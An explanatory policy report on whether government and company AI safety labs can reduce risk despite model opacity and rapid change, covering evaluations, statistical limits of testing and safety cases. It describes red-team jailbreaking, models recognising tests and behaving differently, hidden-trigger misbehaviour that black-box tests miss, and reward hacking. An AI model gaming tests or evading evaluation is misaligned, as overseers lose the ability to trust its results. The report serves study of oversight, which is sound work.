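# Can AI safety research labs reduce risk in advance when AI systems are opaque and keep changing?

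## What are these labs, and what would count as success?

An AI safety lab is an organisation or team that studies, tests or tries to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence systems. Some belong to governments, some belong to the companies that build the systems, and a few are independent non-profits. Most work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Britain and the United States announced the first government labs in November 2023. By 2026, nine countries and the European Union belonged to an international network of these labs.

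The labs are supposed to reduce risk in advance. Sceptics doubt that they can, arguing that nobody can see why an AI system behaves as it does and that the systems change faster than researchers can study them. Judging this argument requires understanding both claims, as well as everything that has to go right before a lab's work makes anyone safer.

### Acting before harm and after it

Ex ante work happens before a product is released, or before it causes harm. For example, engineers crash-test a new car before it goes on sale. Ex post work happens after harm. If a car injures somebody, the victim can sue, investigators can examine the wreck, and the manufacturer can recall the other cars. For AI, ex ante work includes testing a model before release and strengthening its safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harmful requests or acting outside its permissions. Ex post work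 includes lawsuits, incident investigations and withdrawing the product.

Crash tests depend on two facts. Engineers understand why steel folds as it does, so they can use a test at one speed to learn something about speeds they haven't tried. The cars sold are also the same as the car tested. AI safety labs can't assume that they understand why a system behaves as it does, or that the system people use is the same as the one they tested.

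An AI system is opaque when there is no reliable way to tell from its internals why it behaves as it does or how it will behave in a new case. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its rules by hand, and the resulting numbers have no labels. Interpretability research tries to explain the model's behaviour from these numbers. *AI Safety Institutes*, an early overview on the OECD's AI policy site, describes two practical consequences of opacity: it is hard to predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs, and hard to find the upper limit of its abilities. Anyone with access to an opaque model can still give it a task and observe its behaviour.

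Adaptability covers three kinds of change. Developers and users alter a system after release by updating it or connecting it to new tools. New models also replace old ones quickly, so researchers may learn little about a new model from a careful study of its predecessor. Jade Leung, a senior official at the British lab, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the speed of the technology compared with governments keeps her up at night. Finally, a system may behave differently in a test than in use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Similarly, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only then. Volkswagen's engineers did that on purpose, but a model might pick up a similar habit in training without anyone intending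 it.

These problems need different remedies. Retesting after every update takes extra work but addresses changes to the model. It doesn't help when a model detects that it is being tested.

### Who runs the labs, and with what money

The UK government founded its lab in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The new name suggested a shift in focus towards misuse by criminals and hostile states, though the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, wrote in a letter that month that risks might also come from the models themselves. The founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Its jobs were to run evaluations, do basic safety research, and pass information between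 governments, companies and researchers. The department also said that AISI is not a regulator, does not declare systems safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release them.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. The Star described one in which members of AISI's red team (the staff who play the attacker) asked a chatbot for the ingredients of a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands more prompts until it complied. The team shares such results with the company concerned, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, because too little effort makes a model look weaker than it is. In 2023, the department listed this problem among the research topics for the new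 institute.

Besides testing, AISI researches methods, such as ways to control a system that does not fully share its operators' aims. It also advises ministers and officials and gives grants. Its Alignment Project offers researchers up to £1 million each, plus computing power and expert support. According to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*, the project's public and private backers include Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and Amazon Web Services.

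The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has a budget of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The budget figure seems to predate a further £120 million that HM Treasury announced in October in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without specifying how many years the new money covers. AISI also has priority access to publicly funded computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

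The American counterpart is much smaller. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By late October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the official budget papers still use CAISI. The new name matches a White House campaign to call AI "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) described with some scepticism in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* The centre is funded through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its funding at $11.0 million, with a request to Congress for $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The think tank IFP puts its operational budget at $15 million and considers even that too little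 for the centre's tasks. At the exchange rate of spring 2026, AISI's £66 million was about $88 million, eight times the official American figure.

Staff numbers for CAISI alone are harder to determine. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions and $56 million for all of the agency's AI work, including CAISI, and requests 34 more positions. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reported that the US institute had around a dozen staff and a budget of $10 million, and its official budget has barely changed in two years.

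CAISI plans to test commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, study Chinese frontier models, and track the general progress of AI. It also works with companies on tests. In October 2026 the firm Scale published a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But the budget request that Gates and Szakal presented gives another purpose for the expansion, to speed up innovation and spread American AI abroad. CAISI could succeed by that standard without making any AI system less dangerous.

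Governments connected their institutes in 2024 through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British lab, the American lab and the network have all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China and India have similar institutes but are not on the list. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice, which advises outside testers on elicitation, choosing benchmarks and making results comparable.

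Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and that none had regulatory powers. (The EU's AI Office, which does regulate, was the exception among their peers.) In the same survey, they noted a concern that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might compromise their impartiality.

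Safety teams inside AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closer still, and their great advantage is access. They can study a model while it is still in training, whereas The Star reports that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. But outsiders have to take much of the companies' work on trust. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and that no one outside, including governments, could verify the results.

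Companies also pay for safety work that others do. Amazon contributes to the Alignment Project, and HM Treasury expects OpenAI and Anthropic to give the British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats. Such support gives outside researchers tools they could not otherwise afford, but it can also make them dependent on firms whose products they may have to criticise. That dependence matters less for a lab that detects pathogens than for one that tests chatbots.

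METR, an independent Californian non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, gets most of its funding from donations. That removes one source of pressure, but METR still relies on companies' goodwill for access to models before release.

### Five conditions for reducing risk

All these labs produce knowledge, and knowledge does not reduce risk by itself. For a piece of work to make a dangerous outcome less likely, five things must hold:

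1. The lab finds something, such as a dangerous ability, a weak safeguard or a better method.
2. The finding is true.
3. It arrives in time to matter.
4. Someone with the power to act on it does so.
5. The resulting fix still holds once the system is in use.

A false finding can be worse than none. If a lab wrongly reports that a model cannot help with a cyberattack, people may relax precautions they would otherwise have kept. This is one good reason for AISI's refusal to call systems safe.

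All five conditions must hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do (an invented figure), the chance that the work reduces risk would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the chance that anyone acts were only 10%, the total would drop to about 4%. Perfecting the lab's ability to find problems would then raise it only to 5%, while raising the chance of action back to 80% would restore the full 33%. A lab with excellent scientists may therefore gain little by hiring more of them if another condition is much weaker.

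The list omits the effect a lab can have without finding anything. A company may test its model harder because it expects an outsider to look, and that reduces risk. I know of no good way to measure this effect, so judging labs only by their findings is probably a little too harsh.

AISI's experience shows how a busy lab can fall short. It publishes technical papers, gives away its testing software and helps write guidance for other testers. Yet in September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If that was right, then despite its papers and tools, AISI could not reach its own finding about that model when a warning would have been most useful.

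The official mission covers only part of the list. To minimise surprise, a lab has to find things, get them right and report them promptly, but acting on the reports is up to companies and ministers. AISI is also cautious about whether fixes will last. In November 2026 it acknowledged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

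### Why success is hard to measure

A year without a disaster fits three explanations about equally well: a lab prevented one, the danger was never real, or everyone was lucky.

Ideally, we would measure a lab's effect by comparing our world with one that is identical except that the lab does not exist. Researchers in other fields approximate this with comparison groups. In road safety, there are enough crashes every year to compare injury rates between cars with and without a given feature. The disasters that worry AI safety labs most are rare or have never happened, so there is no rate to compare. There is also no natural control group, because a handful of companies build the frontier models and the same few labs test many of them. Even if a lab clearly succeeded, as when AISI reports a weakness and a company repairs it, we would not know whether the company's own team would have found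 it a week later.

Secrecy also makes success harder to judge. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. It has good reason to, because attackers could use a published method for breaking a safeguard, but outsiders can't check what became of the findings. The American centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The same Associated Press story, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), adds that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders now have little evidence for judging whether the centre's work is accurate, let alone whether anyone uses it.

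Counts of papers, tests and grants are easy to collect, but they are weak measures of success because they track a lab's activity rather than any reduction in risk. "Minimise surprise" is a better target, because one can at least check whether officials knew about a new AI ability before the public did. But a government can know about an ability and still be unprotected against it.

Looking for evidence on each condition separately is more promising. In advice that the AI Security Institute summarised in 2026, France's institute recommends that testers with limited resources first establish what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The institute suggests this for setting priorities, but it could also serve as a measure. If a lab wrote down those answers before each test, anyone could check afterwards whether the decision had changed, which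 would be evidence on the fourth condition. To get evidence on the fifth, testers would have to attack the repaired system again after release, with whatever tools its users had added by then.

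## Why might such labs fail to reduce risk?

A lab that wants to prevent harm seems to need some idea of what an AI system will do. Sceptics think that opacity and adaptability put this knowledge out of reach. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To prevent harm in advance, a lab must predict how an AI system will behave once people are using it.
2. AI systems are opaque, so nobody can predict that behaviour from a system's internals.
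3. AI systems are adaptable, so tests of how they behaved in the past are a poor guide.
4. There is no other good way to predict it.
5. Therefore, research done in advance will not reduce risk much.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form. Different people hold different parts of it, and most of them write about regulation rather than research. This report reconstructs the argument by joining those parts, adding the fourth step, which is usually left unstated, and applying the result to labs.

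### Who holds which part

The demand for prediction comes from writing on regulation. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) say regulators have long assumed that firms can predict their risks. For example, a regulator can hold a bank responsible for controlling the risks of its business because the bank can foresee them. Reed and colleagues think AI systems that act without human approval undermine this assumption.

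*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are so opaque that tests before release can't assure safety without major breakthroughs in interpretability. No theory of language models matches what engineers know about car crashes, and in the paper's experiments, changing a few characters could turn a refusal into dangerous advice.

Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that AI systems keep learning, depend heavily on context and develop behaviour that nobody designed, all of which limits what anyone can foresee before release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

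*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives a small example of how much a change of setting can matter. Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude lost money. Months later, Anthropic tried again with improved models and better oversight, and got much better results in its own offices. But when the same system ran at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

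*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) mathematically analyzes testing in which testers can see only a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a certain trigger, which appears in a fraction ε of test questions. The chance that *n* independent questions all miss the trigger is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To use invented figures, if ε is one in 100,000 and the testers ask 10,000 questions, they have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But if the trigger appears in one in a hundred real conversations, it will appear in about 10,000 of every million.

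Testers can improve their odds by making their questions more like real ones, which raises ε. But this is difficult when the trigger is whatever cue the model uses to recognize that it is no longer being tested.

### What opacity and adaptability threaten

A lab's work reduces risk only if the lab discovers something true in time and someone acts on the discovery with lasting effect. When a model is opaque, researchers may never test for a dangerous ability because nothing they can see inside the model points to it, or they may test for it badly and wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

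Because AI systems can adapt, a lab's findings may also be wrong if the model behaves differently during testing. They may come too late if the company replaces the model before the lab finishes studying it. A fix may fail after an update or once users connect the model to new tools.

Even if labs overcame the problems of opacity and adaptability, they might fail to reduce risk because nobody acts on their findings. A minister, for example, can ignore an accurate report about a system that everyone understands.

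### "Cannot work" and "works less well"

The argument has a strong form, that such labs cannot reduce risk, and a weak form, that they reduce it less than their funders suppose. In the invented example used earlier, each of five conditions had an 80% chance of holding, so the work had a 33% chance of reducing risk. If opacity cut the chance of a true finding to 50%, and adaptability cut the chance of a lasting fix to 50%, the total would fall to 0.8³ × 0.5², or about 13%. That would be a serious loss, but a funder might still pay for a 13% chance of preventing a disaster. For the strong form to be right, at least one condition must have almost no chance of holding.

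Impossibility proofs seem to be the best support for the strong claim that labs can't reduce risk in advance, but the proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) only rules out predicting a system's exact actions. It argues by contradiction that if a person could predict every decision of a system smarter than any human, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system. The paper allows that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. For example, a casual chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's next move. Similarly, a lab needs to know whether a model will help someone make a weapon, and it can find out without predicting the model's exact words.

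*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) argues that no method of proving an AI system safe can offer a 100% guarantee. This may well be right, but seat belts save lives without such a guarantee. The argument is an objection only to labs that promise certainty, which AISI does not do.

The strong form also depends on the claim that prevention requires prediction, which seems false. An electrician fits a fuse without knowing which appliance will fail. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies didn't need a prediction that anyone would succeed before they acted. This doesn't show that the safeguards worked, but if they stopped even a few attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the strong form is false.

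The weak form remains, and it is much harder to dismiss. It is about quantities that no proof can settle, such as how often labs get things right and how long fixes last.

### The argument's origins in law

Much of this reasoning predates today's language models. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the American attorney Matthew Scherer (2016) argued that AI would be harder to regulate than cars or nuclear plants, partly because of how people develop it. He described AI research as discreet, because it needs little visible equipment, and diffuse, because collaborators can work in different countries. He also called it opaque, and discrete in the sense that people design the components separately and without conscious coordination.

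Scherer, however, mainly used "opacity" to mean secrecy. Companies keep their code to themselves, and outsiders may be unable to work out what it does. One of his remedies was a law requiring companies to publish their code, but that would do little to make a modern language model less opaque. Some developers already publish all the numbers that make up their models, and people who download them still can't tell just by reading them why the models behave as they do.

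Scherer also saw difficulties in foreseeing what a system would do after release and in controlling it. His example of unforeseen behaviour was C-Path, a program that studied breast cancer samples. It found that the tissue around a tumour was a better guide to a patient's prospects than the cancerous cells themselves, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. Courts may hesitate to blame designers for behaviour that surprised everyone. On control, he thought action in advance would be necessary if systems capable of escaping all human control proved possible, a view that supports the case for the labs.

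The philosopher John Danaher restated the case in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He separated the ex post problems of foreseeability and control from four ex ante problems in research, and judged diffuseness and opacity the most serious of the four. Diffuseness worried him because addressing it requires global coordination, which has a discouraging record on climate change and nuclear proliferation. He also broadened the meaning of opacity. A system might be hard to inspect because its parts are proprietary, or because the system itself is creative and autonomous. The second reason is closer to the kind of opacity that matters now.

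Scherer's replies have held up better than some of his worries. He expected large, visible companies to dominate AI because they had the money and computing power, and he expected their dominance to make the work less discreet and diffuse in practice. That has largely happened, so a lab at least knows which companies to ask for access.

He also came closer than anyone else here to the sceptics' conclusion about research, writing that government-subsidised safety research was unlikely to have a significant impact on its own. His reasons differed from theirs in that he thought private spending would dwarf the public money and developers would need some inducement or obligation to use the results. These doubts would apply even to a fully transparent technology that never changed. He thought such research could still complement a wider set of laws.

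Scherer argued that regulatory agencies may struggle to adapt as AI changes. Experts on today's AI may find it hard to judge tomorrow's, and a rule may take effect only after the product has caused harm or become obsolete. The problem with expertise applies equally to a lab's staff, but slow rule-making is less of a problem for labs because they can publish a warning without first holding a public consultation.

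### Too early to know, too late to change

An older problem underlies these legal worries. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of the early stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. For example, few people in 1900 could have foreseen suburbs that depend on cars, and now that the traffic is obvious, moving the houses would be expensive.

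Scholars of technology law also describe a "pacing problem", according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), in which legal institutions can't keep up with technical change, so lawmakers may not yet understand what better-informed people already do. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

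This dilemma only partly supports sceptics of early work, because it also includes a reason not to delay. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) stresses that early design choices and security practices shape what governments can do later, and that the chance to set up effective oversight may not last.

Collingridge thought his dilemma could be overcome. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) mentions two ways to do so: keep the rules flexible, or try as early as possible to predict the futures that a technology might bring. Funding a safety lab is largely an attempt at early prediction, which is a natural response if the problem at the early stage is ignorance. The dilemma alone is therefore not enough to support the sceptics' case. They also need to show that opacity and adaptability make knowledge about AI unusually hard to gain, or unusually quick to go out of date.

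### Rule-makers who looked the wrong way

*Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives historical evidence that early knowledge about AI becomes outdated. The draft AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 was more than 100 pages long but never used the terms "large language model", "transformer" (the design behind most such models) or "generative". Its definition of high-risk systems covered uses in education and law enforcement but did nothing to constrain systems that act independently. Early American laws were even narrower. A 2018 California law covered undisclosed bots in sales and elections, and a 2019 Illinois law covered AI that evaluates job interviews.

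The two scholars explain that policymakers at the time worried mostly about discrimination and state surveillance, which are real harms. But within three years the main regulatory concern was a technology that the drafters had not named. OpenAI had already released GPT-3, a language model of the kind the 2021 draft omitted, in 2020. Better-informed advisers might have caught the omission, so the episode is partly an argument for having a lab.

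Their other example is nuclear power, where the mistake lasted much longer. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of reactor types that differed greatly in safety and efficiency. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors, which use ordinary water as the coolant, came to dominate the industry worldwide, although even then experts did not consider them the most promising for either safety or efficiency. Work on alternatives such as molten salt reactors stalled, and engineers are only now reviving it.

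Bryan and Teodoridis conclude from such cases that governments should restrict AI in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable, and they lean towards liability after the fact for other harms. Two examples aren't enough to estimate how often early rules go wrong, since nobody has counted the early rules that worked. But they make it plausible that a confident early judgement can be mistaken and harmful.

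### The same problem with AI agents

The EU's lawmakers repaired their omission late in the negotiations by adding separate rules for general-purpose models, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount, before the Act came into force in August 2024. Then companies began to sell AI agents, which use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight. The drafters had written as if a system had clear boundaries and fairly stable risks at release, but an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions that its users give it later. Regulators may therefore receive a report that was accurate when the company wrote it but misses the greatest dangers in use. The EU has also postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, more than six years after the first draft.

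*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that people may know what an agent is for, but nobody can predict, certify or specify in law the particular actions it will take. The model, the software around it and its permissions together determine how an agent behaves. Reed and colleagues make the related point that the developer knows the model's flaws and the customer knows how the agent will be used, but nobody sees the whole. This is a problem for labs as well as regulators, because a lab that tests a model before release is testing one component of products that other firms have yet to build.

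These papers agree on the difficulty but disagree about the remedy. Tran concludes that, because prevention has limits, governments should give more attention to what happens after harm, such as compensation, without giving up prevention. Reed and colleagues think that opacity and adaptability also weaken supervision after the event. If an agent's behaviour is unpredictable and no one can explain it reliably, one breach reveals little about whether that agent, or a similar one, will do the same again. A court could still order compensation, but investigators would struggle to learn from the breach, so a sceptic can't treat opacity and adaptability as problems for early research alone.

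### How far the lessons apply to labs

Almost all of this evidence concerns rules, and most safety labs don't make rules. The Atomic Energy Commission could shut out rival reactors because companies needed its permission to build, but AISI issues no permits. If Britain had founded AISI in 2021 and told it to study the wrong threat, it would have wasted money and staff time, but no company would have had to build a worse product. A lab can also reassign its researchers within weeks of a surprise, whereas the EU needed more than three years to turn its draft into law.

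Bryan and Teodoridis treat research differently from restrictions, and they do not use their history to argue against safety labs. They argue that joint work by companies and universities can produce information that helps governments target later rules better. They also suggest that a standing body such as the British institute could help keep rules up to date, provided stakeholders see it as fair and independent of the firms concerned.

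Founders of a safety lab face the same ignorance that leads regulators to write bad rules. They have to choose what to study, and in 2021 they might well have hired experts on facial recognition. Once a technology has become entrenched, the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma, a lab is also in a worse position than a regulator because it can only give advice. Since nobody has to follow that advice, a lab avoids the damage that a bad rule can do, but it also can't enforce a good one.

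The reactor mistake may also recur in a milder form. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate the riskiest general-purpose models by "state of the art" methods. If regulators come to judge compliance by the tests that government labs favour, developers will have a reason to build models that do well on those tests, including any that measure the wrong thing. A lab could then steer the industry without issuing a rule, and changing course would become harder.

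A lab can also change course for reasons unrelated to science. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) points out that the US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years. The Commerce Department could do that by announcement, whereas the EU would have to pass another law to repeal the AI Act.

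## Does opacity stop a lab from knowing whether a system is safe?

The sceptics say that nobody can predict an AI system's behaviour from its internals. This is largely true of today's frontier models, so a lab has to learn about a model by watching what it does. How much the lab can know depends on how far it can trust a sample of the model's behaviour.

### Why nobody can read a network like code

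A bank's payment program might contain a line that refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance. A programmer can read that line to learn how the program treats such withdrawals from every account, including accounts that nobody has tested.

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the numbers that training produced (the weights), adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers until it has a probability for each possible next word. A researcher with access to the model can inspect every weight and follow every multiplication, but won't find a single weight that makes the model refuse to help with poisons, because the refusal depends on a great many weights at once. Those weights also help the model write recipes and correct grammar.

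Labs therefore sample a model's behaviour by giving it tasks, recording what it does and counting the failures. Medicine has made much progress this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, because they could see its effects on patients.

### What a clean test record is worth

If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent test runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A model with failure rate *p* has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through all *n* runs without misbehaving, and the bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

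After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, testers would need about three million runs without a failure. They can automate that many short chats, but tests in which an agent works for hours or a biologist has to judge each answer are far too slow and expensive to run that many times.

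The rule of three counts every failure equally, even though a single usable plan for a biological weapon might be a disaster and a thousand rude replies a day would be a nuisance. It also relies on failures turning up at random, whereas an attacker keeps rewording a request until something works. A low average failure rate therefore gives little reassurance when an attacker can try 10,000 times.

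The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. If a system answers three thousand exam-style questions without a failure, the bound applies only to questions of that kind. The runs must also be independent, so twenty versions of one request provide less evidence than twenty different requests.

### How much the wording matters

Stanovsky and colleagues measured how much a safety score depends on the wording of requests. They drew 160 harmful requests from AIRBench, a collection of 5,694 based on regulations and company policies, taking ten from each of 16 categories. A program produced 20 versions of each request, changing details such as capital letters, punctuation and the introductory phrase but not the harmful content. They gave every version to 11 openly available models and used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each of the 35,200 responses was a refusal.

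For most of the models, the score differed by at least 5 percentage points (8 of the 160 requests) between the best and worst wordings. For Mixtral 8x7B, the gap reached 20 points (32 requests). In one case, a model refused to explain how to smuggle cocaine but gave an outline when the same question had a slightly different introduction.

These gaps are between the highest and lowest of 20 results, so a typical change of wording matters less. The paper's statistical test is also hard to interpret, because it found significant differences in a median of 11 out of 45 pairs of wordings, but 20 wordings make 190 pairs. The models were small, with between 7 and 70 billion weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether frontier models are steadier or fail on different wordings.

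Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that approval based on benchmarks will "falsely certify unsafe systems". Their data support only the narrower conclusion that a test with one wording is unreliable. Testers who try 20 wordings can report the range of results and the worst one, as this team did.

A lab that has tested twenty wordings of a prompt still can't know whether a twenty-first would do more damage, because nobody has a theory that ranks prompts from mild to severe the way engineers can rank crashes by speed.

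### Testing on real conversations

Labs can make tests more like real use by building them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI's researchers tried this. They took conversations between people and an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Another model searched the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the results to forecast how often each kind would occur after release.

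The researchers tested the method on GPT-5.4, fixing the forecasts used in the main analysis before they looked at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release. For 12 of the 13 kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of the change right. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. Across three releases, most forecasts of the actual rate came within a factor of two to five.

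The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

Opacity seems to have had little to do with this error. The researchers separated the causes and found that the largest misses came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as poor imitations of the tools the model uses. Better engineering could fix many of these differences without anyone understanding the model's weights. With a perfect imitation of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

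A simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Overall, the simulation did no better than this assumption. But it came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half, which are the cases where a lab most needs a warning.

It can't do much about very rare disasters, however. The researchers set out to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies. By the rule of three, ruling out rates above that takes about 100,000 replies without a single case, and the misbehaviour could still occur in up to 30 replies per million. The study also left out business customers and conversations with file attachments.

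Outside labs face a further obstacle because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally can't see private conversations. The best evidence on how models behave is therefore often available only to the companies that built them. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats, were weaker but still informative, so outsiders can do a rougher version of the same work.

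### Proving that an ability exists, and that it doesn't

A single success can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, as when it breaks into a well-defended test network without help. Even a hundred failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have prompted it badly or given it poor tools, or the model may have held back.

METR (2026) ran into this difficulty in June when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on its abilities quickly. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. It would have needed more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends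 and evidence from Anthropic.

Failures are more informative when the test is much easier than the dangerous task. Someone who can't swim one length of a pool won't swim the English Channel. In the same way, a model that can't plan a routine laboratory experiment is unlikely to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Labs could rely on this reasoning while models failed easy tests. As models pass them, testers have to build harder ones, and the gap in difficulty between the test and the dangerous task shrinks.

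In November METR (2026) reported on a later model, Mythos 5.2. METR was "uncertain, but [thought] it's unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research. The evidence didn't justify a firmer answer, but this one is still useful to somebody deciding how many precautions to take.

### Safety cases

A lab that can't prove a model safe needs another way to set out what it knows. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them.

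A safety case needs an objective, a scope, evidence and an argument that connects them. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example for an imaginary frontier model:

- The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year.
- The scope states who can use the model, with which safeguards, and how much the model may improve before the developer has to write a new case.
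- The evidence includes test results, consultations with experts and reports from people who attacked the system.
- The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, which safety researchers call an inability argument.

Testing alone could never support that objective, because by the rule of three it would take 30 million years of use without a disaster. Aircraft engineers justify claims of very low failure rates partly by reasoning from components that they understand and can test separately. An opaque model doesn't divide into such components, so the argument for its safety needs a different basis.

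The easiest way to argue that a weak model is safe is to show that it can't cause serious harm, but that argument no longer covers some dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. For known weapons, the case for releasing the model therefore has to rest on safeguards and limits on who can use it. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

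Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to a full safety case. One chapter deals with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic breaks its argument into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

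A critic can dispute one of these claims rather than a general assurance that everything is fine. The overall verdict can also change. In the September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

Critics in other industries have long complained that safety cases create false confidence, because a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Research on safety cases for misalignment is also young. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of the field, found that none of the work it cited on the subject had been formally peer reviewed.

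### When a model recognises the test

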